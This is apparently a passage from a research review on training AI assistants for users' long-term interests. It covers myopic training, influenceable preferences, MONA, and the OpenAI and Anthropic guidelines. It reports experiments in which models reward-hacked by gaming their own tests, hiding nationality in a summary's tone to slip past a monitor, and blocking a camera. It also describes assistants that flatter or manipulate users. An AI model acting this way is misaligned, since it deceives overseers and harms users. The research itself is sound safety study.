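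They see coherent extrapolated volition as an improvement on following present preferences, but object that it still makes people's wishes the final authority. The extrapolation already includes accuracy and competence, since it asks what people would want if they knew more and thought better, but it doesn't guarantee honesty or lawfulness. If idealised humanity approved of some kind lies, a system following its volition would tell them, even though the floor forbids them.

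Kazeev and Phan justify the floor in two ways that can conflict. They say that honesty and predictable rules help people pursue almost any goal, and that the floor expresses what people want from AI when they reflect. Suppose that most people, after careful thought, would allow an AI system to give a dying person false comfort about an estranged child. The second justification would then support the lie. To reject it using the first, Kazeev and Phan would need evidence that even rare lies of this kind damage trust enough to matter, which is plausible if people know that assistants tell such lies.

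The paper presents an argument and reports no trained model. Its claim that a system following ratings would "lie a great deal more" overstates how much ratings reward falsehood. Sharma and colleagues found that raters favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored correction above agreement on most prompts. Kazeev and Phan concede that choosing external tests over popular preference is a choice rooted in a tradition. Their floor requires less guesswork than extrapolating humanity's wishes, but somebody still has to decide what belongs in it.

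### Asking a model what someone would have wanted

Language models make a modest form of extrapolation seem possible. A LessWrong contributor proposed in *Alignment* that a model should do what its user would have wanted it to do, and a commenter noted that this was a one-person version of coherent extrapolated volition. Another commenter objected that a model trained to predict text would reproduce what people write about such wishes, including invented versions. If asked what a wiser version of its user would say, the model might write a convincing speech by a wise character that has little to do with the user.

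Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system could model how people reason with limited time and attention, then use formal rules for argument to infer what they would want after thinking harder. A language model might translate between ordinary speech and those rules, while a program that people can inspect does most of the reasoning. Since a person's starting beliefs may support several consistent conclusions, the researchers recommend keeping all of them. This resembles Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open where the spread is large.

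Kazeev and Phan want systems to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. They also discuss asking people directly what they would want if one of their beliefs were false. Fred could answer easily, and so could many users with an ordinary misconception, but someone convinced that the police are following them might refuse to consider the question. Yudkowsky would call Fred muddled if he refused to discuss being wrong and was still indignant when he found box A empty.

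Developers could test short-distance predictions. For example, a model could predict how a thousand grant applicants would change their ratings after reading the funder's rules. The developer could then show them the rules and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. A perfect match would be too much to expect, since the people in Keswani and colleagues' study were not always consistent in their own judgments.

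Success on that test would be weak evidence that a model can extrapolate over medium distances. The applicant can read the rules in a minute, but nobody can give them twenty years of reflection on whether to stay in research and then ask their present self whether the model predicted the result correctly. If the assistant also advises the applicant during those years, its advice can make its prediction come true.

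## Short-horizon training as a safety measure

An assistant that advises someone for years also shapes the person who will rate its advice. If training rewards the assistant for those later ratings, the assistant can get higher ratings by improving its advice or by changing the person. Some safety researchers therefore recommend myopic training, which rewards each action only for its immediate evaluation, so that the assistant gains nothing from how the person changes afterwards. They disagree with critics who blame in-the-moment ratings for flattery and want training to take later consequences into account.

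### Two policies over four conversations

Researchers call the total reward that a system learns to maximise its return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the reward for one step, and γ, the discount factor from the *RLHS* formula, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1, every reward counts in full. If γ is 0, only r₀ counts and the training is myopic.

Suppose a user has four conversations with an assistant and rates each one from 0 to 1. The assistant has two possible policies, or ways of responding.

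| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Policy B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

Myopic training favors A because 0.7 is greater than 0.5. Training on the full total favors B. The policies are tied at 1.4 after two conversations, so training favors B only if the horizon is at least three. With discounting over all four, B wins if γ + γ² + γ³ is greater than 1, which happens when γ is above about 0.54.

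Policy A could be a tutor that gives a student the answer to an algebra problem when asked, and Policy B a tutor that makes the student try it first. Policy B annoys the student at first, but by the second conversation the student can solve such problems and is pleased.

Policy B could also work by flattery. It tells a lonely user that their friends have never appreciated them, which is uncomfortable to hear. The user then sees those friends less, comes to depend on the assistant's praise, and rates every later conversation 0.9.

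The tutor and the flatterer get the same ratings, so no method that learns only from ratings can favour the tutor. Long-horizon training rewards both, and myopic training rewards neither. Asking the users again at the end would not help, because both users are satisfied.

### Preferences that a system can change

The tutor and the flatterer both change the person who gives the ratings. Standard reinforcement learning assumes a single fixed reward function, as if a user's standards stayed the same however long they talked to the assistant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person's cognitive state consists of their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state.

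In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. His running total goes from −100 to 0 to +100, so from the third step on, converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone. A myopic system would leave him alone because the first rating is negative.

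Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states and cannot return to the first. If the changed person would give a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, changing them is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon. Any initial loss of reward affects only how long the horizon has to be. They also note that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to determine what the system should do.

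Shortening the horizon reduces the incentive to influence people because it rules out any influence that takes more steps than the system can plan for, and leaves less time for the rewards of influence to outweigh what the system gives up to get them. But it also hides harms that come later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes users trust the next recommendations less. A short-horizon recommender chooses clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

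Since no horizon is always safe, the researchers compare eight goals that a designer might give a system whose users change.

| Whose wishes the system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Can reward converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted earlier, so it gives even more licence to change them |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in their first preferences |
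| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better than they would have alone |
| The person's at each moment, but without affecting how they develop | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| The person's immediate reaction only | Can reward clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Those of one version of the person | The designer has to choose the version |
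| Those of every version of the person, compared with having no system | Often leaves the system nothing to do |

Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition as a goal that favours one version of the person. They say ordinary RLHF resembles both serving the wishes people have at the end and serving their immediate reactions.

Serving someone's starting preferences is not always the safest choice, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps pushing him to continue because that is what he originally wanted.

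Requiring every version of the person to prefer having the system to not having it could distinguish the tutor from the flatterer. The student would probably choose tutoring over no tutoring, both before and after learning algebra. The lonely user would probably not have agreed in advance to drift away from their friends, even though they are content afterwards. But the earlier self has to judge the whole course of events, and a rating of the first conversation covers only that conversation.

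### How later rewards get back in

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender that is rewarded for predicting what users will click. It can earn more reward by predicting better or by changing its audience into people who are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning method does not respond to it. Myopic training hides the incentive to change the audience, but a different training method can reveal it even if the reward stays the same.

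They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should still defect, so frequent cooperation is a sign that later rewards are affecting what it learns.

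Ordinary learners with γ = 0 almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each copy still learned with γ = 0, but cooperation became common, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, because learners that happened to cooperate scored better and were copied more often.

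AI companies do something similar when they train several versions of an assistant and release the one that does best in an A/B test. Suppose each version learns only from single conversations, but one happens to behave like policy B. That version will win a test that covers four conversations, by 3.2 to 2.8. Choosing between two or three versions is much weaker selection than the experiments used, but the selection adds up if a company repeats the choice with every update.

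Later rewards can also influence learning through averages. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much each action earns, mostly cooperated in three of five runs with γ = 0. Its choices came in streaks, so its estimate for cooperation came mostly from cases that followed earlier cooperation, which earned 0, and its estimate for defection came mostly from cases that followed earlier defection, which earned −0.5. Each action's estimate therefore included the effects of the action before it.

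A reward model could make the same mistake if it pools ratings from many conversations. Policy B's ratings average 0.8, compared with 0.7 for policy A. If the reward model cannot distinguish users the assistant has already won over from other users, it will score policy B's style of reply more highly, and training on those scores would favour B even with γ = 0.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each learner between copies of its environment so that it does not benefit from its own earlier actions. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in a simulated news service. There, showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article. Recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate faster, but also changed users' interests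 and the mix of users more. The audience usually ended up with a single type of user.

The simulation shows that the choice of training method can affect how much recommenders change their users. It was built so that recommendations changed users, so it does not show how much real recommenders do this.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Myopic training on ratings alone would never produce the tutor, whose first conversation goes worse than policy A's. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the short horizon without giving up on long-term benefits. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the system receives

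reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a group of experts or another model. Ordinary long-horizon training adds up the rewards that actually followed the action. MONA instead adds the overseer's estimate to the immediate reward, and the system learns from this sum with γ = 0.

In the four-conversation example, an overseer who sees the tutor ask the student to try the problem might add 0.3 for the expected learning. The tutor's first conversation then scores 0.8, above policy A's 0.7. The overseer adds nothing when the flatterer belittles the user's friends, so that conversation stays at 0.5, below policy A's score. The overseer can tell these two policies apart despite their identical ratings, but only by recognising what each is doing.

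Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which a model cheats by taking several steps that would not succeed separately. They compared MONA with ordinary long-horizon training in three environments.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then a program that passes them | To write trivial tests and programs that passed only those | To write programs that did better on independent tests |
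| Summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary | To hide the nationality in the summary's tone | To decide about as well as possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole in a small grid, watched by a camera that ends the game | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one programming problem, the model had to sort a list of numbers. After ordinary training, it repeated one test ten times, on a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Models trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward because the ordinarily trained models were better at exploiting the faulty measure.

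The researchers invented loan data in which an applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, but their finances predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A model given ordinary training beat this by describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. It almost never triggered the monitor that penalised mentions of nationality.

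The loan task is better evidence about the short horizon than about the overseer's approval. The researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in the tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality. The programming task was also artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

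None of the three tasks involved people whose preferences could change, so applying the results to users requires a further inference. A system that slants a summary to influence its own later decision resembles an assistant that influences a user to get better ratings later, but a user may be easier or harder to influence than the system.

### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses no performance if the overseer's foresight is perfect. They also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onward, MONA does at least as well as the expert. With a real overseer, the system cannot learn strategies that are good for reasons the overseer does not understand. Their example is a move by Google's Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer would have marked it down, but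 it turned out to be brilliant.

The grid task shows this drawback on a small scale. The system solved the task with a one-step horizon when approval was accurate, but needed a longer horizon when approval was very noisy or absent. That longer horizon was not necessarily long enough for the system to learn to block the camera.

For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where developers can usually still detect and correct cheating. They developed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

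A later test replaced the perfect overseer in the grid task with a learned one. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) first confirmed from DeepMind's released data that agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and agents trained with MONA never did. Heath then trained simple models to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and used their predictions as approval. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval.

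This probably reflects too little training. Heath trained that version for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. Most of his results also come from single runs. He points out that a system that fails at everything has no chance to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned overseer would keep the system safe once it became competent.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

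An obvious way to improve the overseer's foresight is to show it the outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary's approval was based on the quality of that decision. The system being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone again, because this led the frozen copy to the profitable decision.

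They see this as a weakness of hindsight feedback, including the simulated outcomes used in *RLHS*. But the two methods address different problems. Hindsight feedback exposes lies whose consequences the customer will discover, but it can also reward an assistant for changing what happens next, including what the customer wants.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to approve only actions that would help them finish the task themselves, but this also restricts the system most. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the system carries on, without seeing what it does next. Relying on a prediction market is riskier, because traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so endorse the cheating. Basing approval on the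 real outcome recreates ordinary long-horizon training.

Zhu and colleagues trained their mental-health chatbot in a way closer to the outcome-dependent end, using a value model that learned from users' behavior over several time spans. They say that training directly for long-term outcomes in dialogue is often ineffective and prone to reward hacking, and they used simulated users to look for harmful side effects before release. A long-term goal can also amount to little more than engagement. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026), for example, describes a method meant to account for the long-term value of conversations, but it bases part of the chatbot's reward on how likely a simulated user is to end the chat.

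### What a short horizon leaves in place

Myopic training removes the reward for making someone easier to please next week, but not the reward for pleasing them now. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy in a single answer, since the user can reward flattery immediately. In the earlier grant application example, the assistant learned to flatter from comparisons of single answers, with no later rewards.

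Under MONA, a model also still has a reason to influence the overseer in the moment, for example by making a weak plan sound promising. MONA removes only the incentive to plan ahead that training creates, so a model may still plan ahead because of what it learned earlier from human writing.

Immediate ratings also miss harm that builds up over many replies. Anderson and colleagues describe a widely reported case in which a late-night speculative chat became an all-consuming story. Over several days, the assistant kept reinforcing the user's sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep, eating and grip on reality got worse. Each reply may have seemed encouraging at the time. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulated five-turn conversations, where individually acceptable replies made the whole conversation worse.

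For present-day assistants, there is stronger evidence that short horizons miss harm than that long horizons might encourage manipulation. Flattering updates and regretted messages have affected real users, whereas the experiments on horizons by Krueger, Farquhar and Heath had no human users. But this is partly because of how developers have trained assistants so far. If they began to reward assistants for users' satisfaction over months, manipulation would become more likely, and it would be hard to detect because the users would be satisfied.

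### When an overseer's foresight can help

An overseer can compensate for a short horizon if it knows about consequences that users cannot see. One example is the small drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured among users of an agreeable chatbot. If further studies confirm this, an overseer could mark down needless agreement as soon as it appears, even when the user likes it. The overseer would be relying on what happened to other people, and the assistant would not be rewarded for what later happened to this user.

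The overseer also needs to see enough of the conversation. A sympathetic reply to someone who fears that the police are watching them may be reasonable the first time and harmful the tenth. An overseer who sees only the latest message cannot tell whether the reply is the first or the tenth. The step must also be small enough to judge, and a single reply is easier to judge than a long plan that the assistant wrote and carried out by itself.

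An overseer's foresight helps much less when the overseer shares the user's blind spots. An overseer who likes confident, agreeable answers will approve them, and one who hears only the user's side of a quarrel can hardly judge it better than the user.

Updating the overseer can also bring back the problem that MONA was meant to solve. Suppose a company trains its overseer on how satisfied one model's users were after six months, then uses that overseer to train the next model. Later ratings would then influence the next model's training, and if the first model made its users dependent, the next could learn to do the same. Measures that do not rely on users' satisfaction with the assistant would reduce this risk. For example, the student's exam results and how often the lonely user still sees friends would distinguish the tutor from the flatterer, even if both had the same ratings.

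Even a well-informed overseer needs to know what counts as useful. An overseer who cares whether a student's homework is finished tonight would approve of an assistant that hands over the answers.

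## Written rules about users' long-term interests

AI companies have started to write down what their assistants should count as useful, including for schoolwork. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) describes a maths tutor, built on one of its models, whose developer has told it to give hints and never the answer. When a student tells the tutor to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, OpenAI counts another hint as correct and the full solution as a violation. A student rating the two replies at the time might well prefer the solution.

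The student's learning takes priority here only because the developer asked for a tutor. If the same student asked ordinary ChatGPT, there would be no such instruction, and under OpenAI's ranking of instructions ChatGPT would normally follow the student's request.

### What users can override

OpenAI gives each part of the Model Spec a level of authority. Users cannot change rules at the top levels, called root and system, but they can change the defaults at lower levels.

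| What OpenAI asks of the assistant | Can a user override it? |
|---|---|
| Pursue no aims of its own, such as selling upgrades | No |
| Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | No |
| Be truthful and objective | Yes, by explicit instruction |
| Keep to the usual tone and style | Yes, even by implication |

The defaults also include avoiding flattery. In February 2025, OpenAI said it wanted "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back when a request goes against the user's "best interests as reasonably inferred from the context" but respects the user's final decision. The assistant should also keep people's long-term goals in mind without acting on them uninvited. If someone has fallen out with a peer, for example,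 it can suggest ways to talk to the peer but must never message them itself.

The rule on reliance is firmer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a root-level section, added in October 2025, that discourages language or behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, reservoirsamples, writing from inside the company, explains that ChatGPT's default personality should be warm but should not invent a backstory or a fear of death, because these would invite dependence.

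In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Under the commitment on revenue, a user who is short of money and asks about a paid plan should hear that the free one may be enough. The commitment on engagement leaves more room for interpretation, because someone has to decide which time is beneficial. In an August 2025 statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. But it also said it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

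In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people return whenever a visit beats the alternative, so return visits are weak evidence that a product serves their long-term interests. Because the Model Spec governs how the assistant answers, managers could follow it fully and still release whichever version brings the most people back. Two months after the August statement, the head of ChatGPT pointed staff to a memo with a growth target for daily users.

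### Reliance that a person would endorse

In the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic appeals both to people's long-term interests and to what they would want on reflection. It writes that technology can easily serve short-term impulses at the expense of long-term interests, and that it doesn't want Claude to do this. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. The case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them.

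Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives. Anthropic warns against flattery and moralising. When a person wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

OpenAI's fixed levels make it easier to predict which request the model will follow, while Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgment of the person. That judgment is hard to make from one request, because users who later regret a drafted message ask for it in the same way as users who don't. Claude could try to find out by asking how closely the message should follow the user's own words, but the question would annoy some users.

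### From a text to a trained model

A written rule affects an assistant's habits only after a developer turns it into examples or rewards. OpenAI described one way of doing this for safety rules, called deliberative alignment, in 2024:

1. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant rules, then writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A grading model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
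3. The assistant trains on these examples without the rules in view, so it has to learn their content.
4. In a further round of reinforcement learning, the grading model's scores serve as the reward.

Anthropic has Claude write conversations in which the constitution matters, draft replies that fit it, and rank alternative replies. OpenAI says that different parts of the Model Spec call for different techniques, and it deliberately leaves the training recipe out of the document.

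A grader applying a written rule answers a different question from a rater. A rater comparing the two replies to the grant applicant decides which is better, and may pick the compliment because it is kind. A grader with a rule against flattery decides whether a reply praises work that needs correcting, so it can give the budget warning the top mark even if 60% of raters would have chosen the compliment.

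Like any AI judge, though, the grader has no information about what happens after the application is submitted, and its errors can be systematic. It may also have learned raters' leanings in training, which would affect how it interprets a phrase like "best interests".

The score for following the written rules is also only one of several rewards. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. *SpecEval* (2025) cites this episode in arguing for testing models against their developers' published rules.

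### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI has published its own test of whether models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the spec. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the conversations, and researchers reviewed each one. In one, a developer has told a chatbot to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The chatbot passes only if it replies with one haiku.

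A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and was also the grader, so it may have favoured answers like its own, although people checked the grading notes against sample replies they had labelled themselves. Part of the improvement also comes from judging old models by rules written after their training. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight its cases by importance or by how often they occur.

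Few of the harms that critics worry about arise in one short exchange. Guo and Wolfe list longer conversations among their planned additions. If lapses were independent, a model that follows a rule in 99% of its replies would break it at least once in 50 replies about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Real lapses probably cluster, because once an assistant has confirmed a conspiracy theory, that confirmation is part of the conversation it responds to next.

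In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. That October it said newer models held up better in its own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing before release. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI, drawing on internal evaluations and clinicians' reviews, estimated that the October model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. OpenAI was measuring its own product, and the results don't show whether users became less isolated.

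When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the system drops part of it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant messages. A user who asked for blunt criticism early in the chat might not know whether the model can still see that request.

Some departures from the rules are easy to spot. In March 2026 OpenAI updated one of its models to cut down on "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases invite another message whether or not the user needs one. OpenAI did not say what caused the phrasing, so the update does not prove that training had rewarded longer conversations.

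### A mode for people who want to be challenged

Anderson and colleagues think rules and product settings will keep being overridden by training if that training still rewards short-term approval. They would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising, and their optional well-being mode is for life advice.

Users would also pick a role for the assistant. A *concierge* would do what they ask, a *collaborator* would think the problem through with them, and a *coach* would challenge them when it matters. The coach would briefly explain any objection, based on the evidence or on goals the user has stated, and the user could overrule the objection or switch roles.

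Anderson and colleagues use "well-being" to mean something like the satisfaction of an athlete who suffers through training for a personal record, not feeling good during the conversation. They suggest combining established life-satisfaction questionnaires with measures suited to the decision in question, and following up with volunteers days or weeks later.

One example of a harm that ratings of single replies miss comes from a user repeatedly asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, even though no single reply deserves a low rating.

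They propose three training signals for such cases, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider the other person's perspective. The second rewards individual turns using a value model trained to predict how the conversation will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their measured results, such as how much users regret them.

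The value model uses potential-based shaping. If the rewards are undiscounted, each turn's reward is the change in the predicted outcome, except for the last turn, whose reward is the actual outcome minus the final prediction. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.4 after the first reply and 0.7 after the second, and the user's later result is 0.8. The rewards are −0.1, +0.3 and +0.1, which add up to 0.3, or 0.8 − 0.5. The intermediate predictions cancel out, so a wrong one gives credit to the wrong reply but doesn't change which conversation scores best overall. If the developer never measures the outcome and uses the last prediction instead, a wrong prediction can change which conversation scores best.

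Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping helps assign credit but cannot define the goal. A goal of low regret would still reward the assistant that turned a lonely user against their friends. The researchers' list of outcomes also includes better relationships and more accurate beliefs, which would count against that assistant. But training on any delayed outcome brings back the incentive that myopic training was meant to remove.

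The paper argues for the mode but does not test it. An optional mode would also mostly attract people who already want to be challenged. The Claude users who believed in elaborate conspiracies were pleased with an assistant that agreed with them, and few would have looked for a coach.

### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change what developers aim at in every mode. Ordinary reward learning assumes that a single score can represent what a person wants, which treats preferences as fixed, complete and independent of context and other people. In their view, people build preferences from reasons and values as they need them, and may have no common scale for weighing those values. An applicant may value both kindness and candour, for example, without having a fixed way to trade one off against the other.

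Scores may suit narrow tasks, but they are a poor target for an assistant that helps with tax forms, grief and marriage, because what people want differs across these tasks. So Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with standards that suit its social role, which they think the people affected should negotiate. Different systems could follow different norms, as tutors and librarians do, and nobody would have to combine everyone's preferences into one.

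A role norm can serve someone without a theory of what is good for them. A pharmacist, for example, warns a customer that two medicines interact badly, whatever his plans in life, and she would be failing at her job if she kept quiet because he seemed happy. An assistant that mentions the funder's limit follows a similar norm.

Users have less of a role in negotiating OpenAI's Model Spec than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. Anyone on OpenAI's staff can propose changes, dozens have written parts of it, and the company has revised it after public criticism. But employees approve the final text, and users who disagree with it can object or stop using the product.

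### Who decides what is good for the user

All these proposals face the objection that what is good for users is decided by somebody else, who may know very little about them. OpenAI concedes that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, their intentions or the safeguards around them. The assistant's judgments also reach hundreds of millions of people with different religions, families and ideas of a good life, whereas a friend who gives overbearing advice affects one person, who can argue back and knows the friend's faults.

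An assistant can wrong users even when its judgment about their interests is correct. An adult who asks for encouragement to leave a secure job and gets a list of risks may feel treated like a child, even if the list is accurate. OpenAI said in its August 2025 statement that when a user asks something like whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than simply give an answer. Someone who has thought about it for a year and wants a frank opinion might reasonably find this condescending.

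Governments can impose such judgments on every provider at once. China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft required providers to assess how dependent users were, intervene if someone seemed addicted, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It also barred them from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact or encouraging dependence. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were to disable custom human-like agents as the effective date approached. Users who valued those agents had no setting to keep them.

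This kind of protection also requires surveillance, because a company can detect dependence only by examining people's conversations and habits. Anderson and colleagues' mode has the same problem, since it would look for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or disrupted sleep. They accept the privacy risk and ask that data collection be minimal and voluntary.

A common defence is that the company only gives people what they would want without mistakes and impulses. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this reasoning in the work of behavioural economists who try to recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of psychological error from their choices. They argue that this method assumes each person has an inner, perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences,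 trapped in a faulty psychological shell.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" discusses a cafeteria customer who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. Someone trying to recover his true preference would ask which he would choose without the error. But he may have made no error. He knows what both foods are and simply feels more like eating the one in front of him. Better reasoning would not remove that feeling, so he may have no hidden preference for either food.

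The same question applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' decision to count only the reflective self's wishes. A person who meant to chat for 20 minutes and stayed for two hours may have lost control, or may have changed their mind because the conversation was good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a related mathematical result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that observed choices, even with a bias towards simple explanations, cannot rule out the absurd theory that people act to frustrate their own preferences. An analyst therefore always has to assume which choices are mistakes, and a company making that assumption can rely on its own view of how people should spend their time.

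The critique is much weaker when a user lacks a fact. The customer who thought the cheapest television played 3D films had a false belief that anyone could check, and correcting it requires no theory about his inner self. The critique is strongest against claims about what people would want if they had more willpower or better values, so a developer who trains an assistant to reduce "regrettable" use has to answer it.

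In later work, Sugden instead proposes giving people the widest opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, and leaving them responsible for their choices. For chatbots, that would favour offering a choice of personalities, including a flattering one. But this approach works less well when users cannot see a product's drawbacks, such as the small drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured.

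Keeping in-the-moment ratings would also involve paternalism, because paid strangers already judge many of the answers under instructions that the company wrote and users cannot change. Written rules at least let users read what the company has decided for them.

### Rules that leave the decision with the user

One reply to the paternalism objection is to let people override the rules. Defaults partly allow this, since a user who wants only encouragement can say so. Anderson and colleagues rely on the same idea, but they admit that labels, default settings and menu design will still steer people, and they want auditors to check these too.

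A person may choose the coach on Sunday and use the override to switch it off on Wednesday night, just when it starts to object. The provider could let users choose in advance to make switching take a day, so that they are bound by their own earlier decision and not by the company's view of their good. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's question would still arise, because nothing proves that a person's choice on Sunday should count for more than their choice on Wednesday.

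Another reply is to limit fixed rules to those that protect people's judgment and leave their aims alone. For example, an assistant can present the other side of a quarrel without telling the user to apologise, or decline to confirm that the police are watching someone without claiming to know that they are not. OpenAI's October 2025 guidance on delusions is similar: the assistant should acknowledge feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. Such rules serve people whether they want a career, a quiet life or a reconciliation, so a company needs to know much less about its users.

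Protecting judgment is itself a value, and some people would rather not have the extra perspective. OpenAI also wants its assistant to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for truth, kindness, self-actualisation and human flourishing. OpenAI treats this as a default that never outranks an instruction.

Children are a special case, because most people accept that adults may decide some things for them. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the assistant should refuse to join in dangerous activities or help conceal harm, and should encourage these users to involve parents or other trusted adults when there is a credible risk.

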